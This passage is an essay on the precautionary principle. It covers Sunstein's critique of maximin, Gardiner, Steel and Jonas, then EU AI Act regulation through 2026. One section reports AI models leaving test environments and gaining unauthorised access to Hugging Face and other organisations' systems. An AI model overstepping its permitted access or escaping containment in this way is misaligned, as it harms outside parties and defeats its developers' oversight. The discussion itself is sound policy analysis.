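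Maximin ignores *p*. The worst result of permission is −10,000 and the worst result of a ban is 0, so maximin favours the ban even if *p* is one in a billion. That is hard to defend when the official knows *p*, but easier when all anyone can say is that *p* lies between almost nothing and 5 per cent, because the expected value of permission may then be positive or negative.

Now suppose that the ban can also lead to a loss of 10,000, perhaps because the technology would have stopped an epidemic. The worst outcomes are then equal, so maximin no longer favors either choice. An official who breaks the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes will permit the technology, since 100 is better than 0. Comparing expected values would require a probability for each disaster, which by assumption nobody has. Part of Sunstein's objection to the strong version therefore also applies to his own substitute,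 although maximin at least gives no answer here, while the strong version gives two contradictory ones.

### His later view of maximin

Sunstein has returned to maximin several times. In *Maximin* (2020), he wrote that it is generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" and likely to reduce well-being, but that it is attractive under some conditions, including when probabilities are unknown. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he acknowledged that maximin may sometimes be necessary.

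Sunstein gives his most precise account of uncertainty in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). The term comes from the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty. Sunstein defends the distinction against Milton Friedman, who thought that one could treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every event. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but the dogs would still face uncertainty. He concedes that pure uncertainty is rare, because regulators can usually at least name a range.

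Sunstein argues that even without probabilities, regulators can often ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would give up by avoiding it. If a new technology might bring $2 billion a year and at worst lose $10 million, maximin favours a ban, but a sensible regulator would probably ignore that rule. Costs also add up across decisions, so a society that pays to prevent every catastrophe of unknown probability may have nothing left to prevent very bad harms that are 90 per cent likely.

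Sunstein's position has changed since 2005 mostly in emphasis. Maximin was never his general rule. He now says more about its possible downsides, and he wants regulators to consider the best cases too, since a technology may promise "miracles". Yet he also ends up more favourable to precaution than he began. He finds strong protective measures reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting would be imprudent, and he accepts ("well, so be it") that people may end up taking too many of them.

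### Gardiner and Steel

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner had already tried to say when maximin is reasonable in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), adapting conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists four conditions: the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, the options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes, and the outcomes they consider are realistic.

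In Gardiner's illustration, one choice leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds has good reason to pick the second and give up the chance of an extra $50. Gardiner's conditions support a ban in the invented example above if society can easily do without the gain of 100, but not if the ban could also end in disaster, because maximin would then guarantee no acceptable minimum.

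Gardiner thought that climate change met the conditions, since the world economy could manage the cost of stabilizing emissions. Sunstein disagrees because he expects that following maximin on climate change would raise energy prices sharply and probably increase poverty and unemployment, which nobody can care "very little" about. He also suspects that the principle is trivial, because anyone would remove a possible catastrophe for almost no cost. That charge is too strong if Gardiner is right that the cost of addressing climate change is large in absolute terms but small compared with the possible damage. So they disagree more about the size of the costs than about the rule.

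*There is no core to precaution* (2009) criticizes Gardiner on different grounds. It describes a few precautionary practices in navigation that are said to match people's intuitions better than his principle does, and that cannot be ranked from weaker to stronger.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Daniel Steel addresses the charge of incoherence and finds most earlier replies to it inadequate. Some defenders require a minimum of evidence before the principle applies, but the side effects of a precaution may meet that standard too. Others say that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to do good. Steel replies that a government acts when it regulates, so the duty not to cause harm also counts against regulations that cause harm.

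Steel's own reply sets two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that officials should prefer the less costly of the precautions that meet the first requirement. Suppose a government bans anything that some scientific evidence suggests might cause many deaths. It cannot use that rule to replace nuclear reactors with coal plants, because the rule would ban coal too. It could use the rule to replace them with an energy source that the rule allows. Steel's example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which President Bush had defended in precautionary terms. Steel argues that the principle cannot justify the war if no version of the principle can consistently recommend it.

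Steel's test removes the contradiction without confining precaution to Gardiner's easy cases, but it does not guarantee an answer. If every available source of energy fails the test, officials must choose a different version of the principle, with a higher standard of evidence or a milder remedy. Steel accepts this and treats both as adjustable, provided that uncertainty does not become an excuse for inaction. Choosing a version then requires the kind of judgement that Sunstein wanted from officials.

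Steel also warns that people have tied precaution to conflicting decision rules. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake may be dying, and experts disagree about whether it will recover on its own, die regardless, or survive only if iron acetate is added. The chemical does some harm to animals that drink the water. Under maximin, the better choice is not to add it, because the worst result of adding it is a dead lake and harmed animals. Under minimax regret, which minimizes how far a choice can fall short of the best one available, the better choice is to add it, because leaving a lake to die that could have been saved is the greater regret. An official told only to be cautious could follow either rule.

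### Faults in the alternatives

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis Versus the Precautionary Principle*, a 2006 review essay in the *University of Illinois Law Review*, Gregory Mandel and James Gathii grant that Sunstein's criticism has merit. But they argue that his proposals fail to solve the problems of cost-benefit analysis, show how deliberative democracy would work in practice or bring social values into the response to threats. They would rather reconceive the precautionary principle so that it avoids his objections.

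Sunstein had conceded much of the difficulty. He wrote that cost-benefit analysis may neglect dangers nobody can establish with certainty, that it does not show who gains and who loses, and that poor people's inability to pay for safety is no reason to leave them unprotected. He proposed supplementing the analysis with public deliberation. The essay's complaint is strongest here, because a government that must deliberate about values, distribution and speculative harms has already moved from calculation to the kind of argument that advocates of precaution wanted.

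### Late warnings and false alarms

The dispute is partly about how often governments take needless precautions and how often they act too late. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published *Late lessons from early warnings*, with fourteen case studies of hazards such as asbestos, benzene and BSE. In most of them, governments acted long after the first credible warnings. But the editors chose hazards whose harm was by then well known, so the cases cannot show how often warnings prove right. They also invited industry representatives to propose examples of needless precaution and judged none of these examples suitable.

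In the agency's second volume (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked for the opposite error, false alarms. They collected 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms and agreed with the label in only four. They judged most of the rest to be real risks, unsettled scientific questions or alarms that had never led to regulation. One of the four was the American swine flu campaign of 1976. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and some of those vaccinated developed a paralysing nerve disease.

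Hansen and Tickner started from accusations in the literature and did not sample precautionary decisions, so four out of 88 is not an error rate for precaution. Once a government bans a substance, researchers have less reason to keep studying it, so a mistaken ban can stay undetected. Such a list is also unlikely to include the patients who went without a delayed medicine. The study still undermines the claim that regulators constantly act on scares, since critics with every reason to find good examples found so few.

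An alarm that prevents a disaster can also look false afterwards. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, quotes Jonas on the injustice of mocking alarmists when things turn out less badly than they predicted: "To have been wrong may be their merit." This is true of some alarms, but as a general defence it would excuse every failed prediction.

### Whether the critique reaches Jonas

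Sunstein attacks a broader rule than the one Jonas proposed. Jonas's absolute prohibition covers only gambles with the existence or essence of humanity, so he could weigh a medicine's side effects against its benefits. This brings him close to Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle. But Sunstein wants maximin only where probabilities are unknown, and even then he considers what would be lost by applying it. Jonas would reject a gamble that carried a 1 per cent chance of extinction even if everyone agreed on the figure.

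Lara Buchak's *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) gives Jonas partial support. She argues that risk avoidance is a better foundation for precaution than aversion to unknown probabilities. A cautious person could then give the worst case extra weight even when the odds are known, though much less weight than the veto Jonas wanted.

The charge of paralysis does apply to Jonas if every course puts humanity at stake. For example, a technology that could destroy the species might also be the only defence against another such threat. As worded, his prohibition would forbid both using the technology and giving it up. The word "essence" is also a problem, because a reader could stretch it to cover almost any deep change in human life, and the more it covers, the closer Jonas comes to the strong version of the precautionary principle.

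Sunstein's psychological argument challenges Jonas more directly. The heuristics of fear requires people to dwell on the worst case, which Sunstein argues makes them lose sight of its probability. Jonas set probability aside deliberately, and the fear he had in mind was cultivated rather than involuntary. The availability heuristic even supports his approach, since nobody remembers an extinction and people therefore have to imagine one. But a vivid story can make a far-fetched disaster seem as pressing as a likely one. Jonas wanted the scenarios to draw on science, yet he set no clear threshold comparable to Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic.

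The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also traces a version of precaution about belief to Jonas, in which evidence of serious harm counts for more than evidence of safety. John Harris and Søren Holm objected in 2002 that this would distort people's beliefs about the world and hold back science. The objection largely doesn't apply to Jonas, because he wanted people to act as if a doubtful harm were certain, not to believe that it was.

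### Tyranny and the noble lie

Other critics object to the political means Jonas considered. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, he asked what kind of state could get people to consume less, and wondered whether Marxism without its utopian hopes might do so better than liberal capitalism. He wrote of a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights". He also considered Plato's noble lie, a falsehood that rulers tell for the public good, and wrote that if the truth is too hard to bear, "the good lie must do service". Kerry Whiteside concluded in 2006 that authoritarian rule follows from Jonas's reasoning, because most people find the science hard to understand and do not want to limit themselves.

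The means are hard to reconcile with the democracy that Sunstein describes, because citizens cannot deliberate about a danger if officials have lied to them about it. In that democracy, officials must give reasons, calm baseless fears and act on serious risks even when the public is unconcerned. Sunstein also wants courts to require clear authority from the legislature before a frightened government restricts liberty.

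Dinneen defends Jonas by reading these passages as applications of the heuristics of fear. On this reading, Jonas wanted people to change their habits while they were still free to choose, so he described the tyranny that an ecological emergency might make necessary. There is good evidence for this, since Jonas explained his "spectre of tyranny" in much the same way in 1987, and in the book itself he hoped that "the grim truth" might inspire the many as well as the few.

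However, if Jonas wrote the passages to frighten his readers into restraint, as this defence holds, those readers cannot easily tell which of his political claims he meant literally. Dinneen himself places the heuristics of fear only one step away from the noble lie. Jonas also wrote that the solution should come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary". In 1979 he seems to have dreaded compulsion but still accepted it as a last resort.

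## Precaution in the regulation of AI, 2021 to December 2026

The European Commission proposed a law on artificial intelligence in April 2021, and the European Union adopted it as the AI Act in June 2024. The Act sorts AI by how much harm it could do and makes companies assess the more dangerous kinds before selling them. Article 1, reproduced in ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws, does not name the precautionary principle, though this approach resembles precaution. It lists the Act's purposes as improving the internal market, promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI, ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and supporting innovation. The term does not seem to occur elsewhere in the Act either, whereas the directive on genetically modified organisms expressly invoked the principle.

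Commentators have supplied the term "precaution" in discussing the EU AI Act. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* presents the Act as an attempt to reconcile precaution with proportionality, so that low-risk AI avoids undue burdens. In *The European Normative Response to the Data Society*, Gulotta argues that the precautionary principle should guide innovation as well as legal interpretation. Courts could interpret the Act according to that principle, since the European Court of Justice already applies it outside environmental law. But how precautionary the Act is depends mainly on its rules, which differ in where they place the burden of proof.

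### Bans, high-risk systems and large models

Article 5 bans some uses, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. *Chapter II*, an online guide to the article, counts ten bans and gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. An authority must show that a system does what the article describes, but a company cannot then avoid the ban by proving the system safe. The bans have little to do with scientific uncertainty about effects. Lawmakers prohibited social scoring because they thought it wrong.

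High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit and policing. Before selling a tool that screens job applications, for example, its developer must work out how it might do harm, perhaps by marking down women, and reduce those risks to an acceptable level. The developer must also provide for human oversight and write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance.

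The company therefore has to produce the evidence, as the seller of modified maize did. But the maize needed an authority's written consent before it could be sold, whereas for most of the sensitive purposes, including hiring, the AI company assesses its own system and declares that it conforms. In some cases a company may decide that a system with a listed purpose is not high-risk, if it documents its reasons. *The European Union's AI Act* objects that the law leaves critical regulatory tasks largely to providers without adequate oversight. The objection is fair, because a duty to produce evidence protects people much less if no outsider examines the evidence before the sale.

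General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have no single use to assess, so the *EU AI Act* treats the computing power used in training as a sign of danger. Under Article 51, a model with "high impact capabilities" counts as posing systemic risk, and the law presumes such capabilities if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Engineers commonly estimate the number of operations by multiplying six by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) and the number of tokens (fragments of training text). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations and stay under the threshold. The same model trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ and exceed it, even if nobody had shown it to be more dangerous.

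This presumption is the most precautionary part of the Act, because the Commission does not first have to show that a large model can do harm. Unless the developer rebuts the presumption, it must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. However, the developer does not need permission to release the model, and the Commission must establish a breach before imposing a fine.

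Ebers (2024), a lawyer at the University of Tartu, criticizes the Act in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* for lacking a risk-benefit analysis and relying little on empirical evidence. Ebers concludes that important provisions are not truly risk-based, although authorities could still apply the Act in a way that is. The criticism about evidence is weaker when applied to the computing threshold, since precaution is meant for cases in which evidence is missing. It is harder to defend the lack of a risk-benefit analysis. For example, a screening tool might discriminate less than the recruiters it replaces, but the company's duty to reduce risks does not clearly require anyone to check whether it does.

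### What the amendments changed

The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July, less than a month before the main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. It postpones these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the original dates would raise costs too much.

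Lawmakers also maintained that the amendments did not reduce the level of protection. That is hard to accept during the delay, when sellers of tools that screen job applicants do not yet have to provide the Act's safeguards for those applicants. But the weak version of the precautionary principle does not rule out the delay, because lawmakers justified it by cost and unfinished paperwork rather than scientific uncertainty.

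A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new date may also keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives companies a reason to sell early, before anyone has checked their systems against those requirements.

Other changes narrow or soften the Act. AI used in a product only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Machinery moves largely to its own legislation. The Act already allowed small and medium-sized companies to submit simpler documentation, and somewhat larger ones may now do so too.

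But the amendments also add two bans, on AI that produces sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material. The bans cover systems built to produce such material, as well as systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. Authorities judge the safeguards against the state of the art, much as German inspectors have judged factory filters since 1974.

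Maior expected the European approach to move from treating the risks of AI as absolute towards emphasizing its benefits, and recalled the *argumentum ad temperantiam*, the fallacy that a position must be right because it lies in the middle. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the Act as a space for perpetual experimentation and regulatory learning. Legal precaution also involves learning, since the Commission's conditions of 2000 require authorities to review their measures in light of new scientific evidence about the harm. The postponement of 2026 instead followed missing standards and complaints about costs.

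### Agents outside their test environments

The postponement left the rules for general-purpose models in place, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists powers to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. These powers apply wherever a company is based, and refusing a request for information is itself punishable. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

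Events that summer raised the question of how far the powers reach. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. In September Google reported that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Soares adds that OpenAI had failed to file a report that the Act required on an incident in May.

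Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The office's first requests to developers of advanced models covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it was still assessing the companies' answers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

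The main legal obstacle is Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act. As quoted by Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a model is placed on the market or put into service. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that placing on the market means the first commercial supply in the Union, paid or free. On a plain reading, a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it falls outside the Act.

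The Commission told Soares that the duties on advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the main training run. This makes good sense for a model that later goes on sale, because the developer then has to answer for how it managed the risks during development, but it is less convincing for a model that never leaves the company. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that, according to OpenAI's own technical report, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident.

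Andrš argues that even unreleased models may fall under the Act, and one of the Act's recitals supports this view. The recital treats a company's own model as placed on the market when the company builds it into a product on sale. It exempts models used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that helps to build the next commercial model might therefore be covered. But recitals guide interpretation and cannot override an article, so a court could still hold that Article 2(8) prevails.

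*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for temporary trials that a developer plans outside the laboratory, with human participants and official approval, so it does not fit an accidental escape well, even if the model breaks into a working company. The Commission may have a better case if it can show that a developer failed to assess the risks of a model it was going to sell. Stanciuc's account of the planned investigations suggests that officials are considering such a failure.

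### Harm before release

The legal difficulty comes from a design that Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described to Soares as "product legislation". Checks before sale work for products that cause harm in use. A toy with a dangerous softener harms a child only after someone has bought it, so a factory inspection comes in time. An AI agent can reach other people's computers as soon as its developer runs it, including during safety tests, so it may cause harm before it is ready for sale.

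The directive on genetically modified organisms requires consent for field trials, since pollen can leave a trial plot long before the seed goes on sale. The AI Act requires no comparable consent before a company trains a large model or tests it with access to tools. If the Act followed the directive's approach, it would treat a risky test as a release in its own right, and the developer could relax containment only after earlier tests had gone well.

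Removing a model from the market afterwards does little about this. Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say that it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut the model down and moved on to another. Pandit would rather have regulators clarify which safeguards they can demand, possibly including restrictions on internet access until a developer has solved the safety problem. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the legal powers exist and wants the AI Office to have the political backing and staff to use them. Even if the powers exist, the office would usually use them after an escape.

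### A ban and a delay

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a United States bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would intervene earlier. Congress has not passed it. Reason magazine (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI (systems that far surpass human abilities) and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI.

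The bill covers development, so a company could not escape it by keeping a model in-house. The bill resembles Jonas's 1987 proposal that the legislature keep control over technologies with potentially irreversible effects. The magazine objects that a broad list of precursors would prohibit useful systems that already exist, but a narrow list might let a dangerous system through. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

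Anthropic has slowed down voluntarily. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that safety research needed a pause to catch up, and Soares reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities.

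In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the six weeks. A small effect is unsurprising when competitors carry on and Anthropic continues much of its research. The estimate measures time gained, but a delay can also reduce risk if Anthropic uses it to secure the model better. Outsiders would need to see the improvements to judge whether it did.

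### Lost benefits, competitors and the proactionary principle

A slower developer may lose its lead to a less careful one. Suppose only the first company to build a very powerful system matters. A careful company has a 70 per cent chance of being first and would then run a 2 per cent risk of disaster, while its careless rival has a 30 per cent chance and would run a 10 per cent risk. The total risk is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10, or 4.4 per cent. If the careful company takes time to halve its risk to 1 per cent, and its chance of being first falls to 50 per cent, the total rises to 5.5 per cent. If that chance falls only to 65 per cent, the total drops to 4.15 per cent.

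The figures are invented, but they show that the objection depends on how close the competitors are. They also support the case for rules that bind everyone. If both companies have to wait, the careful one keeps its 70 per cent chance, and any safety work done in the meantime lowers the total. The European rules partly achieve this because they apply to every company that offers a model in the Union, but they don't apply to companies that offer none there. An American ban would leave foreign developers free to continue unless other governments joined it.

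Delay can also harm people when nothing goes wrong. If AI speeds up the search for new medicines, some patients will die during a pause who would otherwise have lived. Jonas argued that people can recover a forgone benefit later, which may be true of humanity as a whole but not of those patients. He could reply that no benefit to individuals justifies risking everyone's existence. That reply applies only to systems that might endanger humanity, so it cannot justify delaying a hiring tool.

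The benefits lost when a technology is restricted are central to the proactionary principle, which the philosopher Max More proposed in 2004. More belongs to the transhumanist movement, which favours using technology to overcome human limits. He regards the freedom to innovate as critical to humanity and puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict it. Under his principle, they must assess risks by the available science rather than public perception, count the opportunities that a restriction would destroy, and keep the restriction proportionate to the probability and size of the harm.

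Most of these demands also appear in the Commission's conditions of 2000, which include proportionality and an examination of costs. The two approaches differ mainly when there is little evidence. More's principle then favours going ahead, on the assumption that people will notice and correct mistakes. That assumption fails if the first clear evidence is an irreversible disaster. The incidents of 2026 were a warning without such a disaster, so even a follower of More could now support stricter containment of tests. A general ban on superintelligence would be much harder to defend under More's principle, because nobody can give a reliable probability for the harm.

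### Jonas and Sunstein in writing on AI

*La Última Frontera de La Filosofía* (2025), a Spanish-language essay on existential risk and the long-term future, applies Jonas most directly. It accepts his argument that older ethics are inadequate for modern technology, and it uses his heuristics of fear to argue for giving the worst scenarios disproportionate attention. It takes the obligation to secure a future for humanity from Jonas and draws on the British philosopher Derek Parfit to reason about that obligation rigorously.

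Combining Jonas's approach with Parfit's helps with a problem Parfit identified. Our choices affect which people will be born, so future people may owe their existence to the policy that harmed their world and can hardly complain of it. Jonas's duty avoids this problem because it concerns the existence of humanity, not the claims of particular people. But the two approaches can conflict. A reader who follows Parfit in comparing possible futures by how good they are might accept a small risk of extinction for a large enough improvement, which Jonas forbids.

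*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines whether the precautionary principle already places a legal obligation on states to regulate AI. It finds relatively strong support for the principle in international law but notes that its exact meaning, and so what it requires of states, is unsettled. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, one of the texts the paper cites, is about environmental degradation, so lawyers who want to apply it to AI must first argue that it expresses a wider duty.

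*A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) cites both Jonas and Sunstein. Its subject is a good example of Sunstein's point that risks lie on all sides. Treating a conscious system as a mere tool may cause great suffering, while protecting a system that feels nothing may sacrifice human interests for no one's benefit. A rule to avoid the worst outcome cannot settle the matter until someone decides which of these errors is worse.
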